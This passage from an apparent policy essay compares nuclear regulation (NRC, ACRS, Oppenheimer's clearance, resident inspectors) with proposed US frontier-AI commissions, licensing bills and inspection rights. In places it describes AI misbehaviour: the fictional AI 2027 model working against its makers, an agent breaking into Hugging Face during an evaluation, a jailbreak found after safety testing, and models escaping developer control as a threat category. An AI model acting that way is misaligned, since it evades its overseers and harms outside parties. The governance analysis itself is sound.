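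Much of the NRC's expertise lies below the commissioners, in its staff and in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside specialists that Congress made permanent in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule of November 17 that ends the required referral of license renewals to the panel and removes the panel's right to propose new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The rule follows a 2025 executive order to cut the panel to the minimum its statute allows, and takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. Nieh says the rule will focus the specialists on new and safety-significant questions, and the panel's chairman has described it as reflecting their mission. They may be right, but the commission can reduce an expert panel's work to what Congress wrote into the statute,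 and an AI commission's advisers would be equally exposed to such cuts.

### An expert board for a government AI project

One way to protect expertise is to give experts voting seats on the board. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs a board for a future in which the US government has taken over developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. Her board would oversee a single state project, so it would judge the work of public officials and their contractors, much as the AEC's critics wanted someone to do in the 1940s.

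The board would be civilian-led and made up of technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Her models for appointments are the NRC and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants and whose members must by law be "respected experts" in nuclear safety. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president fill that board. She does not specify how many seats the AI board should have, how long members should serve or who could remove them.

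The board would mainly decide whether to allow the training of a large model at a new level of compute, and the use of a model inside the project for specified kinds of research. Technical teams would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. They would submit one before the main training run, after it, before any internal use, and before giving the model access to more systems or data. If they couldn't make the case, the project would stop there. Board members would have the same access to data centers, information and personnel as on-site contractors.

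Reversible decisions, such as approving a new test or changing a reporting rule, would need a simple majority. Letting a model past one of the checkpoints, or resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule means four votes, so any two members could stop the project. Combined with the NRC's party limit, the rule would also prevent any party from approving a dangerous step alone. This works only if the statute requires two-thirds of all seats. If it required two-thirds of members present, a president could leave two seats vacant, and two of the remaining three members could approve the step.

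Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board no authority over strategy. It could halt a model, but it would have no say in whether the United States then negotiated with China, or on what terms. She wants this limit partly because a board with power over both safety and strategy would be dangerously powerful. She also admits that there is no clear line between the two, since worry about a competitor can affect how much risk people will accept. This seems the weakest point in the design. The board would set the acceptable level of risk, and a member who would tolerate a 1% chance of disaster when a rival is two months behind, but not when the rival is two years behind, is making a strategic judgment, however the statute classifies it. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had the same difficulty, because their reasons were partly technical and partly moral.

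### A commission on the securities-regulator model

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* to turn the government's AI testing institute, now CAISI, into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners with staggered terms would lead the agency, and experts would work alongside them. The president would nominate the commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and the president would choose one as chairman, as at the SEC. The agency would regulate private developers, licensing the training of large models, the operation of large computing centers and the applications that developers build on licensed models. Fees from those it regulates could fund it.

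The proposal leaves the number of seats and the length of terms to Congress. It limits each party to "half-plus-one" of the seats. With five seats, that is three and a half, so a party could hold three. With six, a party could hold four, a 4–2 majority on a commission meant to be roughly balanced. An odd number of seats avoids this two-seat margin.

ControlAI would add two expert bodies. A Scientific Advisory Group, drawn from leading universities, would give technical advice. An AI Security Board "staffed by experts" would set the thresholds for licensing and could order the shutdown of dangerous models, after hearing from industry, the intelligence agencies and the defense department. These are some of the scheme's most important powers, but the proposal doesn't explain who would appoint the board's members, how long they would serve or whether the commissioners could overrule them. The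 rules about party and Senate consent apply to the commissioners, who might not control licensing thresholds or shutdowns. ControlAI's parallel version for other countries has no commissioners, only a board with the same powers and an advisory group.

It does argue against placing the agency in the defense department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on how they deal with Americans would make it hard for a regulator there to work with US companies. It is more open to placing the agency in another civilian department, such as Energy or Homeland Security, although the regulator would then be less independent.

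Members of a party-balanced commission may not understand a safety case and may defer to whoever explains it to them. Expert members may understand it well but still share the assumptions of the people who wrote it. A statute could reserve two or three of five seats for technical experts and leave the rest open, so that each group can question the other.

### Who counts as an expert

Reserving seats for experts works only if Congress can define an expert, and AI researchers disagree sharply about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that respondents to the largest survey of published machine-learning researchers gave lower estimates of risk and longer timelines than people who work directly on safety, and that researchers at the leading companies expect AGI much sooner than academics do. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who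 knew them tended to be more worried.

She therefore warns against treating a record of publications in machine learning as proof that someone can judge these dangers. She thinks candidates should show specific knowledge of how AI could escape control or help someone cause mass harm. This is sensible for a board that must judge those dangers, but it also affects how the board will vote. If familiarity goes with worry, a test of familiarity will select worried people. They may be worried because they studied the evidence, or they may have studied it because they were already worried, and we can't tell which from the survey. A president who wanted a less worried board could ask for distinguished publications instead, and could reasonably defend that choice.

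An outside list like the National Academy's would take some of this choice away from the president, but the Academy would face the same disagreement. Congress might do better to require at least one member from each of several fields, such as computer security, model testing and the regulation of another hazardous industry. People from those fields are likely to disagree about AI, and a board that heard their disagreement before voting would be harder to capture than one drawn from a single school of thought.

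Independence from the companies is just as hard to define. Developers employ many of the people with hands-on experience of frontier models, and in a nationalized project those people might all work for the body under review. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking to CAISI, to independent research groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and to defense officials who test complex systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both had METR evaluate their models. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may depend on it for access to future models, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

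Recusal, in which a member stands aside from a case that involves a personal interest, can handle a few conflicts but not many. If three of five members had recently worked for the same developer and all stood aside when its application came up, the other two could not form a quorum of three. Appointing people from different companies helps only a little, since a former employee with shares in one developer also has an interest in what happens to its competitors.

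### Clearance and the Oppenheimer case

Members and advisers who work on military technology usually need security clearance, so the executive can bypass the rules on appointment and removal by denying someone access to secrets. J. Robert Oppenheimer had left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the AEC. In December 1953 President Eisenhower ordered that he be cut off from secret information, after a former congressional aide accused him of being a Soviet agent. The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had argued for military custody of the bombs in 1948, set out the charges in a letter. Most concerned Oppenheimer's past ties to Communists, which the government had known about for years, but the letter also cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

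A three-member board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. On June 29 the commissioners voted four to one not to restore it. Lewis Strauss, who had favored the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now chairman and voted with the majority. The dissenter, Henry Smyth, was the only scientist among the five. Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the next day, so the AEC could have ended his access by not renewing it or by not consulting him. After the formal proceeding, other advisers also had reason to fear that they might lose their clearances for giving unwelcome advice.

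In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, because the commission had used a flawed process that broke its own rules. This may have restored his reputation, but he had died in 1967, and it could not change the decisions made without his advice.

The government had real reasons to control access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and stolen model weights could be as useful to a rival as those designs. But the executive grants clearances and may also be a party to the dispute. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a clearance denial. Even if the president could not dismiss an AI commissioner, officials might still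 withdraw the commissioner's access to the evidence. This is already a practical concern because the test for which models count as "covered" under the June 2026 order is classified.

The NRC statute gives every member "full access to all information" relating to the job. An AI statute could copy this and give confirmed commissioners access by virtue of their office, without a separate clearance, as federal judges and members of Congress have. It could also let staff and advisers appeal to a panel outside the department that objected to them, with a deadline and written reasons. Presidents might resist on constitutional grounds, because the Supreme Court in *Egan* traced control of secrets to the president's role as commander in chief. Even so, officials would have to refuse access openly, so Congress could ask them why.

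### The committee in "AI 2027"

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, illustrates how much can depend on one committee seat. It is not evidence of how a real committee would behave. In the story, researchers at a company called OpenBrain find signs that its model, Agent-4, is working against its makers, and they set out their concerns in an internal memo. After the memo leaks to the press in October 2027, the government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes company leaders and several government employees. Some researchers ask the committee to stop using the model. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

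If one of the six had voted the other way, the vote would have tied 5–5. A motion to slow down normally fails on a tie, so Agent-4 would have stayed in use. If the motion had instead been to keep using Agent-4, the tie would have ended its use. Under a rule like Hastings-Woodhouse's, which requires two-thirds of the votes to continue, four of the ten members could have stopped the model, two fewer than the number who voted to slow down.

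Anyone able to replace the holder of that one seat would therefore have had great power, and the committee has almost none of the protections written into law for the NRC. It rests on a contract, and the story mentions no fixed terms, limit on members from one party, or rule against voting on one's own company. The committee later grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the president. The president formally has one vote, but if the other officials serve at will, the president can replace any who disagree and may in practice control half the committee. The scenario does not recommend this ending as a roadmap, although it does favor the decision to slow down.

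## Licensing: permission before the act

In AI 2027, the effect of a tied vote would have depended on the wording of the motion. A licensing law settles that effect in advance, because the applicant can't act until a majority approves.

Politicians sometimes use the word "licensing" for duties weaker than getting permission first. Registration requires a company to tell the government that it exists and what it makes. Notification covers particular acts, such as the start of a training run, but the company can go ahead once it has sent the notice. In an audit, an outsider checks the company against a standard and writes a report, usually while the product stays on sale. Of the three state laws compared in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), only Illinois's requires audits of frontier developers. If the government can rely only on a court order, it must discover the danger,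 sue and persuade a judge before anyone has to stop.

Unlike these weaker duties, a license requirement makes a company wait if officials do nothing. Some AI bills fall in between, because they make a developer wait for a review but let it release the model if the reviewers miss a deadline.

### How the NRC licenses a reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may possess or use a reactor without a license. In March 2008, for example, Southern Nuclear applied for a combined license to build and operate two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which it runs. Under an older procedure, still in use, a company first gets a construction permit and later applies for an operating license. The NRC's staff checked that Southern Nuclear's application was complete enough to review, then studied the design, the site and the environmental effects, sending the company questions as they went. The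 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the application separately. Throughout, the company had the burden of showing that the plant would be safe.

People with a stake in the outcome, such as neighbors, can ask for a hearing, usually within 60 days of a public notice. They have to identify a specific dispute about the application. A board of administrative judges then hears the dispute, and the losing side can appeal to the commissioners. The Act has long required a hearing on permission to build a reactor even if nobody objects, and the commissioners held one on Vogtle in September 2011. On February 9, 2012, they voted four to one to grant the license. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding promise that the plant would apply the safety lessons of the Fukushima accident. Opponents sued in a federal appeals court, which ruled for the NRC in May 2013.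 Since the Supreme Court's decision in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), only parties to the agency's proceeding can bring such a suit.

Vogtle's review took just under four years. Before loading fuel, the company also needed the NRC to accept that it had built the plant as the license required, which the NRC did for the first of the two reactors in August 2022. Some newer reviews are faster. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a reactor in Wyoming, and the NRC staff finished their safety review about 21 months later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set itself an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors.

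The NRC can also refuse a license, and it can do so without finding that a reactor is dangerous. In January 2022 it rejected an application that the start-up Oklo had filed less than two years earlier, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety equipment for the NRC to judge whether its reactor was safe.

This procedure suits a reactor because a reactor stays in place and changes slowly. Its first operating license can run for 40 years, so a four-year review covers a long period of use. A developer may replace a frontier model within months, so even a one-year review could take longer than the model stays in use.

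### What an AI license would attach to

An AI license could cover the developer, a training run, the use of a model inside the company, its release to the public, or the data center where it runs.

Licensing the developer would suit a product that changes every few months. A commission would examine the company's security, testing and management from time to time, and the company could release models in between without asking permission. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley leaned this way in their September 2023 framework, which would have made licenses conditional on programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The weakness is that a well-run company can still train a dangerous model.

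Licensing each training run would let the commission step in at the earliest point, before there are any weights to steal. But the commissioners could not test a model that does not exist yet, so they would have to decide based on a forecast of its abilities. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King avoided this problem in an April 2024 proposal, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). Under it, a developer would only have to notify the oversight body before training, but would need a license before release.

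Most bills concentrate on release, so they tend to miss what happens inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The agent used an unreleased model and began its attack inside a test, so the bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, and a license required only for release would not have covered the breach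 either.

Release still deserves separate treatment, especially for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Under the tiers in the senators' 2024 framework, a low-risk model could get a license for open release, while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers or to the public in a limited form.

A release license also needs a rule about changes, since developers keep adjusting models after launch. Congress could borrow the definition of "substantial modification" that the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) uses to decide when a developer must publish a new report. The bill defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, that calls for a fresh look at catastrophic risk. If Congress used the same definition to decide when a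 developer needed a new license, the commission could face applications every few weeks.

Data centers are the easiest of these for an inspector to find, but their owners may rent them to many customers and know little about what those customers train there.

### The federal proposals

Between 2023 and mid-2026 the main proposals in Congress moved away from licensing, although some members have recently come back towards it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee creating an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. Four months later the subcommittee's chair, Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Hawley, proposed an independent licensing body.

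The 2024 framework kept the license but left Congress to choose the licensing body. It suggested an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. In December 2024 the framework's four senators and Maggie Hassan turned it into a weaker bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (US Senate, 2024). The bill let a new under secretary of commerce choose whether to review a model before release, and prohibit the release if the review found that the developer had not done enough about biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

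Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, proposed in September 2025 to collect evidence first. Under their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025), a developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing an advanced model. It would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request, and could face fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The rule would apply above a set amount of compute, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill attaches no decision to the test results, so no model could fail. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which might include licensing.

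The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would license auditors rather than developers. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. To qualify, the risk would have to be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property.

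In most cases, then, a developer could release a model under this bill without prior approval. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* fairly objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. For example, a developer would have to report the theft of its weights even if nobody had yet come to harm, but the secretary could not restrict the model without finding a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build new models, but the reported changes do not include a license.

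The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closer to licensing. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model before release and could extend the review by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. He may be right about clearances, but an NSA review would be a military review, conducted under rules written by a civilian department.

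Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill with a much narrower power. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model and would bar every other agency from suspending one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the conditions: a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. This is the court order described at the start of this section, except that the government could seek it before the harm happened.

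Three other proposals have not become bills. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a center-left think tank, calls for mandatory vetting by CAISI or IVOs and would bar any model that failed from the market (*Check Before Launch*, Sexton 2026). MeriTalk reported that Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework on October 7 under which independent auditors would confirm, before a model's release, that its developer met federal standards. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agency modeled on the NRC. If Congress copied the NRC faithfully, the new agency's applicants would also have to wait for a decision.

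| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | If nobody decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Independent oversight body | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | No deadline set | History |
| Senators' extreme-risk framework (April 2024) | One of four possible bodies | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No license, so no release | History |
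| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Under secretary of commerce, with appeal to the secretary | Planned release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | No ban without a finding; reviews due in 90 days | History |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Nobody; the Energy Department only tests | Release above a compute threshold | Release allowed if the developer takes part in testing | Pending bill |
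| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce secretary | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Model stays in use | Pending bill, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Homeland Security Department | Reported incident | System keeps running | Pending bill |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | NSA, under Commerce rules | First release or substantial modification | Release allowed after the deadline | Pending bill |
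| Third Way's vetting (August 2026) | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Planned release of a frontier model | No deadline set | Think-tank proposal |
| Cantwell's framework (October 2026) | Auditors, using NIST standards | Planned release of a covered model | Release appears to wait for the audit | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk above the harm thresholds | Model stays in use | Private draft |
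| Khanna's agency | Agency modeled on the NRC | For Congress to set | On the NRC's rule, the applicant waits | Public call |

None of the five formally introduced bills in the table would set up a commission. Each gives its main powers to a department or an official whom the president can dismiss at will, so the previous section's rules on terms, parties and quorums would not apply. The four pending bills also have little time, because any that has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent that bill to two committees on July 23.

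### The case for licensing, and the objections

Supporters of licensing argue that the harm from a frontier model may be irreversible, that tests can detect the danger beforehand, that a public body can judge those tests, and that a delay costs less than a mistake. These claims depend on each other. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one release in a thousand would cause $1 trillion of harm. If a review catches half of the dangerous models, it prevents an expected $500 million of harm per release and is worth doing if the delay costs less than that. If it catches only one in twenty, the figure falls to $50 million.

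One argument for licensing is that some events, such as an epidemic or the publication of a model's weights, cannot be reversed. However, Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Sexton, who supports vetting, concedes that the catastrophic effects are still theoretical, though he thinks the cyber capabilities behind them are real. Most leading models also run on their developers' own servers, where the developers can switch them off. The government relied on this on June 12, when it in effect withdrew permission for two Anthropic models.

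The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence about more capable models, since a license is meant for the first model that could cause one. The argument that models can be switched off is stronger, and suggests that a hosted model needs a lighter license than an open-weight one. But switching off a hosted model doesn't help if someone has stolen the weights or the model has already told a user how to make a pathogen.

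Testers of AI models mostly try many prompts and tasks and see what happens, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave because they understand the physics. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't easily show that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better prompt. According to Sexton, this happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 when another company discovered a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The June 12 order followed. He adds that CAISI's $15 million budget is too little to assess models systematically. Tests can also cause harm, as in the breach at Hugging Face.

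One answer is to ask testers a narrower question. Under the 2024 Senate bill, officials would first have estimated how well a person could create a biological or cyber threat without the model. Developers would then have tested whether the model raised the danger above that baseline, which is easier to measure than whether a model is "safe". Another answer is that tests need not be conclusive if the applicant carries the burden of proof, as Oklo did. But this is also where weak evaluations most damage the case for licensing, because if nobody can prove that a model is harmless, a strict commission will refuse every application and a lenient one will approve any that includes a long enough report. The commission would do better to grant short licenses with conditions and review them after seeing how people use the model.

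*A competent and fair public body.* Critics of licensing worry that large companies will capture the regulator. A firm with hundreds of lawyers can handle an application that would overwhelm a start-up, and incumbents will be involved when the commission sets its standards. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made many people suspicious for this reason, and the same concern could apply to a bill that Anthropic drafted. Private auditors may be even easier to capture, since developers would pay them under the FRONTIER Act.

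Supporters answer that the rules would apply only to the largest companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covers "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Thresholds do protect small firms, but they have to be written carefully. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would therefore not need an IVO, even if it had the most capable model in the world, unless it had affiliates with enough revenue. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describe it, would cover this laboratory because high spending alone is enough. It applies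 to any developer of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Political interference is a separate risk, and a thorough licensing law could make it worse. Sexton warns that if an executive agency controls releases, a future administration "could weaponize" that control for reasons other than safety. He thinks IVOs might be better insulated, but notes that in the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary still makes the decision. A multi-member commission would make interference harder, provided that the president could not dismiss its members at will, but none of the introduced bills includes one.

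Licensing may be too slow for frontier models, which appear every few months, because agencies can take years to decide. Sexton's example is a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. Delaying an AI model would leave hospitals and researchers without it, and defenders of computer networks might face attackers who use a foreign or stolen model. Officials have little reason to weigh these losses fully, because people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for a benefit they delayed.

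The AI bills set much shorter deadlines than the NRC. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would wait at most 60 days for an answer before it could release without one. The 2024 Senate bill gave the under secretary 90 days for a review and 90 more for a second one, and the commerce secretary another 90 for an appeal, so a developer that used every step would have waited about nine months. Nine months is fast for a regulator, but it might be longer than the model's useful life.

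Supporters of licensing answer the objection about delay by saying that licensing needn't apply to every model, and that a few weeks matter little next to a catastrophe. This is persuasive for a model with clear signs of danger, but much less so for a routine update. A commission could quickly approve models that score below a set level on its tests for danger and spend its time on the rest, though it would have to trust the tests to identify which models need closer review.

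### Did the NRC choke nuclear power?

Opponents of an "NRC for AI" often say that the NRC strangled the nuclear industry. Trump made this case in his May 2025 order, noting that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978, only the two at Vogtle had entered service.

The numbers are right, but licensing explains only part of them. Utilities were canceling orders by the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, and later they could build gas plants for much less. After companies began applying again, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites between 2012 and 2018, but the utilities finished only two. The owners of a pair in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and construction never began on most of the others.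 Vogtle's owners waited four years for a license and then more than eleven years for the first reactor to enter commercial service.

Regulators did add to the cost in less direct ways. In the 1970s and 1980s they changed safety rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Long, uncertain reviews also discourage people from designing new reactors, an effect that can't be measured by counting licenses. The NRC seems to have made nuclear power slower and more expensive, but the industry would probably have struggled anyway.

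Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic draw the opposite lesson from the same history in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They credit the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies under a single federal regulator, with helping the United States commercialize and lead in the technology. Companies invest more readily when they know the rules. But the 1954 commission also had a duty to promote the industry, so its record is a poor guide to what a body devoted to safety would do.

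The NRC comparison also bears on whether benefits can make up for danger, a question the AI bills answer differently. By law, the NRC must insist on adequate protection of the public regardless of cost. Auditors under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass that test at a level of risk that would rule out a less useful one, so a company might include its sales forecast in its safety case.

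### Free speech

A company may have a constitutional right to publish software, though it has none to run a nuclear reactor. American courts treat a rule requiring official permission to speak as a prior restraint and presume that it is unconstitutional. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export rules requiring a license to publish encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case but never issued a new one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide how far the government may regulate it.

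Model weights are a harder case than source code, which people write and read to exchange ideas, because nobody can read a file of billions of numbers. A model's text looks more like speech, but in May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether model weights or output are speech.

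Nuclear secrecy produced the closest precedent. In 1979 the government invoked the Atomic Energy Act and persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case when others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Even for an article about the hydrogen bomb, officials thought they had to argue before a judge that this particular article was dangerous.

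If courts treated the release of a model as speech, they would probably look to *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law. It held that a censor must decide within a short fixed period, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. Under the NRC's procedure, by contrast, the applicant must prove its case and wait as long as the decision takes. Anthropic's draft bill, with its federal judge, comes close to the *Freedman* rules. The American AI Security Act has the fixed period, but the developer would have to sue.

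The government would have a good reply in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), where the Supreme Court held that permit rules unrelated to the content of speech don't need all of these safeguards. Officials could argue that they are regulating what a model does, such as breaking into a network, and not the ideas it expresses. This argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, where the test is partly whether the model will answer certain questions.

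The constitutional risk of licensing depends on what the license covers. A license for a data center or a training run regulates equipment and industrial work, and courts would probably accept it. A license to publish model weights is the most open to challenge, although the argument from irreversible harm is also strongest for open release. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by giving the commission a short deadline to decide on open-weight models and requiring it to ask a court for any longer delay, with sealed evidence where the danger is secret. The commission would then need its evidence ready within weeks, so it would need access to the model and the developer's records well before the application arrived.

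## Inspection: the right to enter, see and report

A commission would get that access through inspection. An inspector needs the right to enter, to see records and systems, to question staff, and to publish the findings. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders a good deal of access, but both offers were voluntary.

In American law, an inspector usually needs a warrant to enter a business if the owner refuses. The Supreme Court decided this in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), after the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a workplace-safety inspector. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency can show that it picked the business under a neutral plan and doesn't have to suspect a violation. Courts waive the requirement for a few closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four: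 liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Congress could avoid the question of whether AI belongs on that list by making access a condition of a license, as it is for nuclear reactors.

### Resident inspectors at reactors

Until the 1970s, federal inspectors visited reactors from regional offices and relied heavily on records kept by the plants' owners. A trial of inspectors posted near the plants began in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Two inspectors covered four reactor sites, according to the congressional auditors' report *Is It Working*. After a study in 1977, the commissioners approved the idea and began sending resident inspectors to 20 sites. They extended the program to every operating plant after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

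From 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave each site one more resident inspector than it had reactors, so a site with two reactors had three inspectors. The NRC (1999) proposed reconsidering this policy to use its inspectors more efficiently, and it then dropped the extra post. In 2002, when the cut applied in full, regional offices had trouble keeping sites covered and finishing the required inspections. The NRC named the cut as one of several causes.

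An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to see the plant as they do. The NRC (2022) therefore limits a resident inspector to seven years at any one plant. Residents usually live nearby, but the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. They must also disclose any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. To keep them objective, the NRC has them inspect other sites as well.

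Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, a nuclear plant's owner must give resident inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can talk to workers in private, and the owner can't lawfully punish a worker for talking to them. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports but leaves out sensitive security details.

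Resident inspectors can order very little. They raise faults with the plant's managers and report them to the regional office. Senior NRC officials issue any formal order to shut down and can make it take effect at once. The owner often has to act sooner, because the license sets out when a reactor with broken safety equipment must shut down.

Inspectors can also miss a danger while working next to it. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The corrosion had taken years, and the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant the whole time. They had the legal right to look, but nobody had followed up the signs of a leak well enough.

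### A board that can inspect but only recommend

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has many of the same rights at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Congress created it in 1988, after the department and its predecessors had judged the safety of their own plants for decades. The Board can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and station its own staff at the sites. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. Because the secretary can reject them, the Board's influence depends mostly on publicity, so it needs good information about what is happening inside the sites.

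The statute that created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board required the energy secretary to give it "ready access" to the facilities, personnel and information it considered necessary. In May 2018 the Department of Energy interpreted that duty narrowly in Order 140.1. The order let officials withhold documents written before the department had reached a decision, and made contractors refer the Board's requests to the department. It also excluded lower-hazard facilities and defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers. The department said that its old manual dated from 2001 and that it wanted clearer responsibilities. A department with many contractors can reasonably want them to give consistent answers, but the Board objected that the order conflicted with its statute. Withholding documents until after a decision also deprives inspectors of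 their best chance to prevent a mistake.

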